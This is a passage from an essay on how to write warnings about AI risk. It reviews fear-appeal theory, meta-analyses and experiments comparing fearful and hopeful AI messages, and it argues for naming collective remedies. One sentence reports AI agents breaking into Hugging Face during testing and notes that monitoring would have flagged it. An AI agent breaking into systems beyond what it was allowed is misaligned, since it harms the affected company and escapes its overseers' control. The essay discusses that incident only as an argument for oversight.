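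1. The reader judges the threat, which has two parts: severity (how bad it would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to her). If it seems trivial or unlikely, she ignores the message and the process ends.
2. If the threat seems serious and likely, she becomes frightened and wants relief. She now judges the remedy, asking whether it works (response efficacy) and whether she can carry it out (self-efficacy).
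3. If both answers are yes, she thinks about the danger and usually does what the message recommends.
4. If either answer is no, she works on her fear instead. She may deny the danger, refuse to think about it, or dismiss the message as an attempt to manipulate her.

A driver who has seen a film about texting at the wheel can reach the last step without noticing. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of people who decide that they can text safely, so they feel better and go on texting.

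In the model, severity and susceptibility add together, as do the two kinds of efficacy, but threat and efficacy multiply. Suppose a reader scores threat and efficacy from 0 to 10. With efficacy at 5, raising the threat from 8 to 10 raises the product from 40 to 50. With efficacy at 0, the product is 0 however frightening the message is. Under the model, the result for that reader is worse than no effect, because she is still frightened and can relieve her fear only through denial or avoidance.

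### A leaflet about breast cancer

Experiments on breast cancer messages show how a writer can change each belief separately. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) quotes one that varied severity and susceptibility. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) describes another that cast doubt on self-examination. The wordings below are adapted from those experiments, except the two that raise efficacy, which were invented as opposites of those that lower it.

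| Belief | Wording that raises it | Wording that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | One woman in fourteen gets breast cancer, and you could be one of them. | One woman in fourteen gets breast cancer. |
| Severity | Many women die of it. | Doctors can cure some cases if they find them early. |
| Response efficacy | Examining yourself is a good way to find it. | Examining yourself is not a very good way to find it. |
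| Self-efficacy | The examination is easy. | The examination is difficult. |

A woman who reads all four sentences in the middle column is frightened but has something she can do about it that evening. If the last sentence instead says the examination is difficult, the model predicts that she will be just as frightened but more likely to ignore the leaflet.

The sentence about early cures makes the disease sound less deadly, but it also gives her a reason to look for it. A writer who cuts every hopeful fact to keep readers afraid may also cut the case for the remedy.

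The remedy also has to work. Large trials later found that teaching women to examine their own breasts did not reduce deaths from breast cancer, so those leaflets could have persuaded readers and still given them poor advice.

### When no one can carry out the remedy alone

A woman can examine herself without anyone's cooperation. Someone who reads that AI companies may lose control of their systems cannot test those systems or order a company to stop. She can write to her representative, and she may have high self-efficacy for that act, meaning she is confident she can do it. But the letter helps only if enough other people write, legislators then pass a law, and the law works. If she gives those steps chances of 50%, 30% and 60%, her estimate of success is 9%. Telling her that writing a letter is easy would not change any of those three figures.

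Denying a danger to feel better also does a person less harm when the danger is shared. A woman who ignores a lump may die of it, whereas one person's silence hardly changes the risk from AI. But the decision of a legislator on the relevant committee or an engineer at an AI company could matter a good deal.

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applies the model to environmental risks as well as health, so the model can describe shared dangers. But a writer warning about AI has to ask whether people believe they can reduce the danger together (collective efficacy). Research on hope and collective action is useful for that question.

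### What the pooled experiments found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined more than a hundred articles. Allen and Witte's French article is a shortened translation of that paper. *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behavior, and only six qualified. Tannenbaum and colleagues assembled the largest collection, and Bigsby and Albarracín later separated the two kinds of efficacy.

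The table gives most effects as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals differ). At *d* = 0.29, the average person who saw the more frightening message scored higher than about 61% of those who saw a milder one or none.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Effect of more frightening messages | Difference that efficacy made |
|---|---|---|---|
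| Witte and Allen | More than 100 articles | Correlations of 0.11 to 0.15, or *d* of about 0.2 to 0.3 | Efficacy helped, but fear did not depend on it significantly |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments | *d* = 0.31 with high efficacy | No effect of fear with low efficacy |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | *d* = 0.29 | 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | *d* = 0.31 | 0.35 with a statement that the remedy works, 0.18 without |

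Frightening messages therefore tend to work, though modestly, and they work better when the audience hears about a remedy. The four results are less independent than they look, because the reviewers often pooled the same experiments. More than half of the experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review also appear in Bigsby and Albarracín's, and Albarracín worked on both.

Bigsby and Albarracín found that the benefit came from response efficacy, which means telling people that the remedy works. Adding a statement about self-efficacy, which means telling people that they can carry out the remedy, made almost no difference (*d* = 0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without). This fits poorly with Witte's model, which requires both. But only one of the 84 reports they used had varied self-efficacy separately from response efficacy, so they could not properly test the effect of self-efficacy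 alone. Self-efficacy may also matter less for remedies like vaccination, which most people already know how to get.

Adding more fear seems to stop helping at some point. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples in which researchers had compared at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did about as well as the moderate ones (*d* = −0.05), though the range of uncertainty (−0.34 to 0.24) is wide enough to include a moderate benefit or harm. Still, there is no good evidence that making a message more gruesome persuades more people once it already makes the danger sound serious.

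### Does fear backfire without a remedy?

Researchers disagree about what happens when a message frightens people and offers them nothing to do. The strong hypothesis, as Tannenbaum and colleagues call it, is that the message backfires, leaving people less willing to act than if they had never seen it. The weak hypothesis is that it works less well or has no effect. Institutions also disagree. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

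Individual experiments differ on whether a frightening message needs efficacy information to work. In one antismoking experiment in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection, the frightening message had a large effect on intentions when it came with efficacy information (*d* = 0.81) and none when it did not (*d* = −0.01). In another, which encouraged women to exercise, the effect was larger without efficacy information (*d* = 1.42) than with both kinds of efficacy information (*d* = 1.22), though each figure came from only 40 women.

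The pooled evidence favours the weak hypothesis. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had a positive average effect even without an efficacy statement, and they found no type of message, remedy or audience for which fear clearly backfired. Witte and Allen found that when efficacy was low, a strong threat still persuaded people more than a weak one. Even Peters and colleagues, who would use frightening messages only where a pilot study has shown that efficacy rises, found that fear had no effect when efficacy was low, not that it backfired.

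There are two reasons not to dismiss the strong hypothesis altogether. First, some people may turn away from a message even if it is persuasive on average. Witte and Allen found that stronger fear appeals increased acceptance of the message but also increased defensive reactions such as denial, and the correlation for defensive reactions (0.20) was slightly larger than those for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. People who reacted defensively were less likely to accept the advice. Second, most participants had to sit through the message, whereas someone watching television can change the channel.

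The other reason is that leaving out a remedy differs from convincing people that they have none. Allen and Witte explain that when a message leaves out efficacy, people rely on their experience and existing beliefs. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung already knows that the remedy is to quit. Researchers have rarely told people in experiments that a remedy is useless or too hard, partly because they consider it unethical. Bigsby and Albarracín found only ten comparisons that used a message describing the remedy as difficult. The average effect was 0.09, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

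Most of this evidence is also about what people think or intend. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 or later, and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a fear appeal and found the same uptake for both.

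### Fear of dangers that people share

About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection concerned health. The effect was 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for the environment and other social concerns, the category closest to AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no such gap, with 0.24 for a similar category and 0.16 for cancer prevention. Both figures for the environment and social concerns came from fewer than fifteen comparisons, so it is unclear whether fear works less well for such dangers than for illnesses.

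Research on climate change suggests how a frightening message about a shared danger might fail. In 2009 Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported two British studies of climate images. Dramatic pictures of damage caught people's attention and made the problem seem important, but they tended to leave people feeling unable to do anything about it. Pictures of household measures such as saving energy made people feel more capable, but also made the problem seem less important. The studies were small and measured feelings rather than actions. They also relied on pictures of household measures, and there are no equivalent measures for AI.

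In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a much larger experiment, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They compared eleven ways of encouraging action on climate change, including a message of doom and gloom. The doom message raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach. But participants could also have real trees planted by completing pages of a tedious number-searching task, and those who had read the doom message earned fewer trees than the control group.

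A campaigner who counted only shares would have judged that message the most effective. Fear may not have caused the drop in tree planting, however. None of the eleven approaches increased planting and several others also reduced it, so people may have had less patience for a dull task after extra reading. The experiment provides good evidence that a frightening message can spread without increasing effort, but weaker evidence that fear itself reduces effort.

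*The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, offers a historical comparison. About 100 million Americans watched its first broadcast on 20 November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues think it made the issue more salient, citing research by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak. But pollsters from George Washington University surveyed Americans just before and after the broadcast and found little change in their views on nuclear policy. Both findings can be right, because a film can make people think about nuclear war without changing which policy they prefer.

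The film's closing caption expressed the hope that it would inspire nations, peoples and leaders to prevent such a war, but proposed no particular step. Frightened viewers who wanted to act could still join the nuclear freeze movement, which already existed. President Reagan saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union eliminating a whole class of missiles. Nobody can say how much the film contributed, since relations between the two countries had changed in many other ways.

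### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

According to terror management theory, people cope with the fear of death by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's values, and they cling harder when reminded of death. In a 1989 experiment, American judges set bail in an invented prostitution case. Those who had first answered questions about their own death set it about nine times as high as the others.

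Trippenbach and colleagues use this theory to argue that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off these defences, so most of the public is likely to dismiss it. But the judges' experiment measured how harshly people treat someone who has broken a rule, and it doesn't clearly follow that people will reject a warning about AI. Someone who became more committed to protecting children might support the warning.

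The theory has also had trouble with replication. By 2010 researchers had published 277 experiments on reminders of death, with a fairly large average effect, but journals' preference for positive results may have inflated it. Many Labs 4, published in 2022, repeated a classic experiment in 17 laboratories, with usable data from 1,550 participants. Some participants wrote about their own death, and then all of them rated the writers of essays for and against the United States. Thinking about death should have increased the preference for the pro-American writer, but it did not, even in laboratories advised by the original researchers. Supporters of the theory replied that the analysis had included laboratories with too few participants, and that the effect appeared when they analyzed the data according to the original plan.

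Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory directly on fear appeals, 89 of which used the word "death", and none of its three predictions held up. However, when researchers measured the response on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for those that did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated the two effects as equal because their ranges of uncertainty overlapped, but the overlap was slight, and effects with overlapping ranges can still differ. A difference would fit the theory's prediction that people push thoughts of death away at first. But the messages also differed in other ways, and those that mentioned death still worked on average. A writer who has reason to think AI could kill people shouldn't remove the word "die" because of this theory.

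### What probably applies to AI

Fear works better with a believable remedy, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. The benefit appears across the meta-analyses despite their different methods, and it doesn't seem specific to health. Stating a remedy may matter more for AI, because readers can't think of one from experience as smokers can. A bare warning that AI could end humanity might therefore do worse than the average health message without an efficacy statement. This is an inference, and experiments with AI warnings would test it better than more research on smoking warnings.

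A writer warning about AI has to show that the proposed remedy would work. "Support AI regulation" gives readers no reason to think regulation would help. A warning based on the Hugging Face break-in can give them one: "Companies should have to monitor their agents during tests, because OpenAI says monitoring would have raised the alarm a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face." That sentence describes a danger and gives evidence for a remedy. But it would not persuade anyone that monitoring could stop a superintelligence, so a warning about that danger needs a different remedy, such as a ban on building one.

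The type of action probably also matters. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked about twice as well for things people do once (*d* = 0.43) as for things they must keep doing (0.21). The two groups of experiments differed in other ways, but effort is a plausible reason for the gap and would apply equally to politics. A frightening leaflet is better suited to asking for one phone call before a vote than for years of campaigning.

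The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over. They come mainly from students and other volunteers reading about illnesses they could do something about, and many audiences for AI warnings are already frightened. Peters and colleagues found that efficacy information had a large effect on people facing a high threat (*d* = 0.71) and none on people facing a low one. This suggests that reassurance about a remedy is wasted on someone who sees no danger.

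A writer can find out which kind of audience they have by asking a few readers why the draft didn't move them. If they say "That will never happen", the draft needs a clearer account of how it could. If they say "I can't bear to think about it" or "Nobody can stop it anyway", they are frightened enough, and the next revision should focus on the remedy.

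## Compare fearful and hopeful warnings about AI

A few researchers have tested fear and hope in messages about AI itself, so a writer no longer has to rely entirely on research about cancer and smoking. A "hopeful" message can be hopeful about AI ("AI will cure diseases and create better jobs") or about dealing with its dangers ("AI could cause a catastrophe, but safety testing could prevent it"). Only the second kind is a warning, and of the experiments below, only Johanna Roniger's compared it with a purely frightening warning.

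### The Oxford experiment

Roniger ran the experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford and shared the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article about AI risk, and the fourth, a control group, read none of them.

All three articles said AI seemed to be advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused them or because they got out of control. Every article therefore presented AI as both a human tool and an independent threat, so the experiment can't show which framing works better. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article began with fear and moved on to hope.

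The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 2% of the control group rated the existential risk from AI at 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. The share of fear-article readers who chose 1 was a third of the control group's. Readers who felt more fear also saw more risk. But they found the fear article less credible, which partly offset its effect.

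The articles' effects on support varied by policy. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and all three articles raised support above the control group's. Average support was highest for the hope article, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant. The fear article raised support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development.

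Roniger looked for the reasons using mediation analysis, which tests whether an article changed an opinion by first changing something else, such as how frightened the reader felt. Readers of the hope article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, which helped explain their support for regulation. Readers who felt more fear tended to support both regulation and the pause more. Those who felt more hope tended to support the pause less, perhaps because people who have just read that safety work is going well see less reason to stop.

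These explanations are less certain than the effects of the articles, because Roniger could randomly assign what people read but not how they felt. Someone already worried about AI might feel more fear while reading and also be more willing to support a pause, even if the fear did not cause the support.

The fear and hope articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months. People who felt more fear or more hope also tended to report stronger intentions to do these things.

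Roniger asked readers to treat the results with caution. The project was a first study of this kind, done in one summer, and Roniger said that it tested too many things without robust hypotheses and that choosing the statistical analysis was difficult. Some significant results may therefore be due to chance. When a forum reader asked what campaigners should do differently, Roniger replied that it was hard to draw solid recommendations from this study alone.

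The same reader pointed out that the experiment used only one article for each tone. Roniger had written all three to keep them comparable, but agreed that they differed in other ways. The hope article might have had a clearer example or a better opening. Because about 300 people read the same hopeful article, their responses are much better evidence about that article than about hopeful articles in general. Fifteen hopeful articles with twenty readers each would test the tone better without requiring more people.

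The hope article also told readers about remedies, so its effect may have come from that information rather than from its hopeful tone. Campaigners have little need to separate the two, because a warning can honestly sound hopeful only if there is a remedy that might work.

### What "no significant difference" means

The lack of a significant difference between the three articles on regulation does not show that they worked equally well. An experiment can miss a real difference if it has too few participants. For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is roughly:

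(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of people in each group, and the answer is in standard deviations. The standard error, √(2 ÷ *n*), measures how much the gap between two group averages varies by chance. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. If two articles worked equally well, the gap would exceed 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from choosing 80% power, so the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

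With 300 people in each group, the standard error is √(2 ÷ 300), or about 0.082. Multiplying by 2.80 gives 0.23 standard deviations. If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that would be about a third of a point.

| Real difference, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 300 people per group | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
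| 0.10 | 23% | about 1,570 |
| 0.15 | 45% | about 700 |
| 0.20 | 69% | about 390 |
| 0.23 | 80% | about 300 |
| 0.30 | 96% | about 175 |

Differences of this size could matter. In the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues, frightening messages with an efficacy statement had an effect 0.22 larger than those without one. If Roniger's hope article had the same advantage over the fear article, an experiment of this size would miss it almost a quarter of the time. Correcting for the three possible comparisons between the articles would make differences even harder to detect.

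Even if the hope and fear articles had produced the same average, a real difference of up to about 0.16 standard deviations in either direction would still be plausible. To show that two articles work about equally well, researchers have to decide in advance what size of difference is too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

The hope article raised support for regulation compared with the control group, so a campaigner who wants a testing law may not need the most frightening warning. For a campaigner who wants a pause, Roniger's results suggest that fear works better.

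### Optimism about AI is a different message

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen compared good and bad news about AI in an experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024, about 3,000 Americans read either a one-sentence definition of AI or that definition followed by an invented news article of just over 400 words. One article described the benefits of AI for health care, jobs, public safety and education, and the other described its risks in the same areas.

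The risk article had the larger effect. On a seven-point scale, it made people's expectations of AI's impact 0.80 points more negative, while the benefit article made them 0.40 points more positive. Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points after the risk article and did not change significantly after the benefit article. Readers of the risk article also agreed more strongly that scientists should understand the possible problems before releasing more AI. But they had less faith in science to solve problems, which could hurt a campaign that relies on scientists.

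The survey excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article. This rule could not apply to the control group, so the groups may have differed somewhat in patience. Still, the articles had much larger effects than the single sentences with pictures that Bingaman and colleagues tested in an earlier experiment. One of those sentences said AI "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 55% among people who saw a negative message and 58% among those who saw no message. A full article probably gives readers more reasons to change their minds than one alarming sentence.

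Two German experiments found weaker effects, though they measured trust in AI rather than support for policies. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 people an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk, and described the chatbot as warm, precise or neither.

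Silva Luna and colleagues report that the progress version raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, but only when the article called the chatbot neither warm nor precise. A few words calling it warm or precise were enough to remove the effect of tone. Their other figures imply a difference of about 0.03 points when the article called it warm and −0.05 when it called it precise.

In the other German experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages that stressed either progress or risk, then talked to a chatbot about a different subject. The article's tone did not significantly affect how much they trusted the chatbot. It had a small indirect effect, because people who read about progress felt less fear, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more. Hope did not explain the results in either experiment. Silva Luna and colleagues planned for enough participants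 to detect small direct effects but warn that they could have missed small indirect ones. They also had no group that read a neutral article, so they can't tell whether the progress article calmed people or the risk article frightened them.

Optimism can also seem unbelievable. In the 2026 focus groups, Engagious tested a script that argued against AI safety rules by promising great advances in health, food production and the economy. Participants doubted many of the promises and did not see AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Liberals liked the specific regulations that Engagious described, but some worried that companies would flout them or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A hopeful warning needs an answer, such as who would inspect the companies and what would happen to one that failed an inspection.

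### Speeches about AI and jobs

The largest of these experiments on tone concerned jobs rather than catastrophe. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read one of three short speeches by an invented politician, and a control group read none. The optimistic speech predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech included both sets of predictions and both promises.

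In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic speech raised that figure by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic speech lowered it by 2.6. People could then choose to sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org, and 45% of the control group were willing to sign one. The optimistic speech lowered that figure by 3.0 points and the balanced speech by 3.5, but the pessimistic speech made no significant difference.

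The fall in willingness to sign petitions after the balanced speech came mainly from the optimistic petition, which favoured AI. Willingness to sign the pessimistic petition fell by only 1.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so the result gives campaigners little reason to conclude that balance discourages action. The balanced speech differed from Roniger's mixed article because it set the dangers of AI against its benefits, whereas the article followed the dangers with ways to reduce them.

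The effect on opinion seems to have faded. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in the policies they wanted. By then Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had fallen, so participants had plenty of other politics to think about. Even so, reading one speech probably won't influence how people vote several months later.

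### Victims and deadlines

Writers can also make a warning more frightening by describing one victim or by saying that the danger will arrive soon. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an honours thesis in which Tabi Ward tested the effect of describing a single victim. In the experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about a harm such as deepfakes or a dangerous chatbot. Some stories followed one victim, and others gave statistics.

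Both kinds of story increased concern about AI, but the stories about one victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was also the only one set in the future rather than based on a news report. So a danger that has not happened can seem vivid if the writer shows what it would do to one person. But the experiment measured only concern, so the more vivid stories may not have made anyone more willing to act.

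Predicting an earlier date for the threat had less effect. In March 2024, Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang told Americans that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. People who saw an early date were not significantly more alarmed than those who saw a distant one. This study too could have missed a small difference, but its result gives writers no reason to choose the earliest date they can find.

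### An evening at Harvard

A public talk gives a speaker much more time to persuade than a short article does. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's answers before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

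That makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares represented each range by its midpoint. The median moved up one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean of the midpoints rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before the talk, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. These groups are very small, but the pattern suggests that a talk like this is more persuasive to people who are new to the argument.

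The event had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after a different talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title and already rated the risk far higher than most people do. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present gave answers that Kestin and Soares could match. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, which is another reason to want an independent repeat.

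An estimate of 70% would not make someone a fatalist. People answering the question had to assume that AI companies would continue "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so someone could give that answer and still expect governments to prevent the disaster.

### What the experiments did and did not measure

The table separates the outcomes because a message can change one without changing another. A dash means the researchers reported no result for that outcome. The table leaves out the German experiments, which measured whether people would trust and use AI rather than whether they would do anything about its dangers.

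| Study | Risk perception | Policy support | Intentions | Behaviour | Fatalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Fear raised it most, then mixed, then hope | All three raised support for regulation; fear did most for a pause | Fear and hope slightly raised plans to read and talk about AI risk | — | — |
| Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen | Risk article raised expectations of harm; benefit article lowered them | Risk article raised support for regulation; benefit article made no clear difference | — | — | — |
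| Battiston and colleagues | No significant change in expectations of losing one's own job | Pessimistic and balanced speeches raised demand for intervention; optimistic lowered it | Optimistic and balanced speeches lowered willingness to sign a petition | About 3% signed, but nobody can tell which speech they had read | — |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* | Stories about one victim raised concern more than statistics | — | — | — | — |
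| Kestin and Soares | Rose after the talk, with no control group | More people strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority, which is not a specific policy | — | — | — |

The behaviour column contains only one figure, and it doesn't show which tone a writer should use. About 43% of the people in Battiston and colleagues' survey said they would sign a petition, but only about one in fifteen of those people did. They had to wait until the end of the survey for the link, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to treat willingness to sign as equivalent to signing.

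Studies that measure opinions may not show which message would get the most people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

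The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Giving people many facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight approaches at getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the approaches. Across the eight, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Eight approaches are too few to measure a correlation precisely, and these results come from a chatbot, so warnings about AI in a leaflet might have different effects.

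A further analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues may explain the mismatch. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Most Americans already favour safety standards for AI, so a US campaign may gain more by mobilising its supporters than by winning over opponents. None of the experiments in the table shows whether fear or hope mobilises supporters better.

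New trials may not settle the matter. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan to show 1,500 people videos in which technology either replaces workers or makes them more productive. The only action they planned to record was whether people opted in to improving their skills, which would show how people protect their own careers but not whether they would support a campaign. The June registration contained no results.

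The fatalism column is empty, so these experiments can't show whether frightening AI warnings make people give up. The closest measure is Roniger's question about whether regulation would be effective, which concerns response efficacy rather than fatalism. Researchers could easily fill the column by adding a direct question about fatalism.

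## Offer something people can do together

Researchers who study protest have long measured efficacy. *Efficacy and Action* (Anspach and Draguljic, 2025) puts efficacy at one end of a scale of perceived control and fatalism at the other, and cites decades of findings that people who feel efficacious are more likely to join in collective action. To move readers towards efficacy, a warning about AI has to show them that a group they belong to could change what happens.

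### Why people join in

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the idea of self-efficacy. According to *Axiological-Identitary Collective Action Model (AICAM)*, an article on the psychology of protest, he considered it essential for turning knowledge into action, since few people do things they think are useless. But the article says protest depends on group efficacy, also called collective efficacy, rather than personal efficacy.

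Bandura held that people gain confidence mainly by succeeding at something, and also by watching people like themselves succeed, while encouragement has a weaker effect. "Together we can make AI safe" is only encouragement, but a report that residents of a similar town changed their council's mind gives readers some evidence that they could do the same.

Two meta-analyses measured the link between efficacy and protest. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined 53 samples on efficacy, with 12,758 people, and found a medium-sized effect. A sense of injustice and identification with a group also had medium-sized effects. Efficacy predicted protest better when people had a grievance about a particular event or decision than when the disadvantage was built into society. This is a reason to write about a specific decision,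 such as next month's vote, rather than the general power of the technology industry.

Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) later combined 403 samples with 123,707 people. Efficacy correlated at 0.40 with supporting or intending to join collective action, but at only 0.24 with behaviour. Squaring those figures shows that efficacy accounts for about 16% of the differences between people in the first case and 6% in the second. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which can't show whether confidence leads people to protest or protesting makes them confident. The researchers sorted 216 effects by whether they allowed a conclusion about cause, and only seven did. Those seven had an average correlation of 0.40, with an uncertainty range of 0.24 to 0.54.

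People also act because they think it would be wrong not to. In the same meta-analysis, moral motives correlated at about 0.35 with both intentions and behaviour, though the figure for behaviour is based on only ten effects. A writer who can't honestly say that a campaign will probably succeed can still appeal to readers' sense of what they owe their children.

Injustice and group identity affect whom the warning should name and whom it should address. *Mobilizing IDEAS in the Scottish Referendum*, a study of voting and well-being, describes group anger and collective efficacy as two ways of coping with unfair treatment that together lead people to act. Readers can more easily feel unfairly treated by a company than by a machine, which may be an advantage of tool framing. Van Zomeren and colleagues also argue that identifying with a group makes relatively powerless people feel stronger. "Humanity"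 is hard to identify with and has no meetings people can attend, so it may work better to address a group such as "nurses at this hospital" or "parents in this district."

### Name a decision that is still open

A message can build collective efficacy by telling readers which decision is still open, who will make it, what kind of pressure could change it, and where such pressure has worked before. Everything in the example below is invented except the last row.

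| What to name | Example |
|---|---|
| The open decision | "Our state has not decided whether AI companies must let independent inspectors test their agents before release." |
| Who makes it | "The nine members of the senate technology committee will vote in March." |
| Pressure that could change it | "Three of them are undecided, and all three hold public meetings in February. Come with your neighbours." |
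| A case where pressure worked | "In 2025 Congress nearly barred states from enforcing AI laws. Governors, state attorneys general and campaigners objected, and the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the plan." |

Each row addresses a different doubt. The first is for readers who think the matter is already settled, and the last is for those who believe politicians never listen. The case should also resemble what readers are being asked to do. A story about Rosa Parks might inspire them, but it would do little to help them judge whether a state senator will listen to them on AI testing.

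If no decision is pending, the writer can ask readers to help create one, for example by getting a candidate to promise a bill. The message should admit that this is a bigger request.

### "What are we supposed to do about it?"

Jacob Coxon's resignation thread accused two companies of gambling with people's lives but didn't propose a law, identify a project that could be shut down or name leaders who should resign. Forlini argued that it was therefore more likely to create anxiety than change. Forlini also wanted evidence, such as emails showing that executives had ignored warning signs. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz similarly accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

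These are two separate criticisms. Emails might have convinced doubters that the companies were reckless, but Forlini's worried friend still would not have known what to do. A proposed law would have given the friend something to support, even without leaked documents.

One reply is that a warning can be worth making before anyone knows the remedy. In June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control published a report on five young men in Los Angeles with a rare pneumonia. Nobody knew the cause, and researchers did not isolate the virus that causes AIDS until 1983. The report alerted other doctors to look for cases, and waiting for a treatment before publishing would have dangerously delayed that. By the same reasoning, a researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone should say so and leave drafting laws to people who know how.

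Other people did start petitions. On 10 September, two days after the thread, someone posted an open letter to Congress on Resistbot, a service for writing to elected officials. The letter, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, cited Coxon and collected 1,577 signatures. Another Resistbot letter, *Enact Meaningful AI Regulation Before It's Too Late*, had 2,756 signatures and was much more specific. It called for mandatory independent safety evaluations and a ban on unapproved recursive self-improvement until independently verified standards show that it can be done safely. The campaigning site Care2 started the largest of the three petitions, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which reached 29,455 signatures.

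Care2's petition has about two signatures for every 10,000 views of Coxon's thread, though many viewers may have acted in other ways. Most people who saw the warning probably never saw any of these requests. A one-line request at the end of the thread could have reached far more of them.

The reply is therefore strongest when the audience includes people who can look for a remedy, as doctors could in 1981. A writer who has no complete solution can still ask the general public to support more time or research: "Nobody yet knows how to control an AI far more capable than people. Ask your representative to support a ban on building one until somebody does."

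### Don't call the spread of AI inevitable

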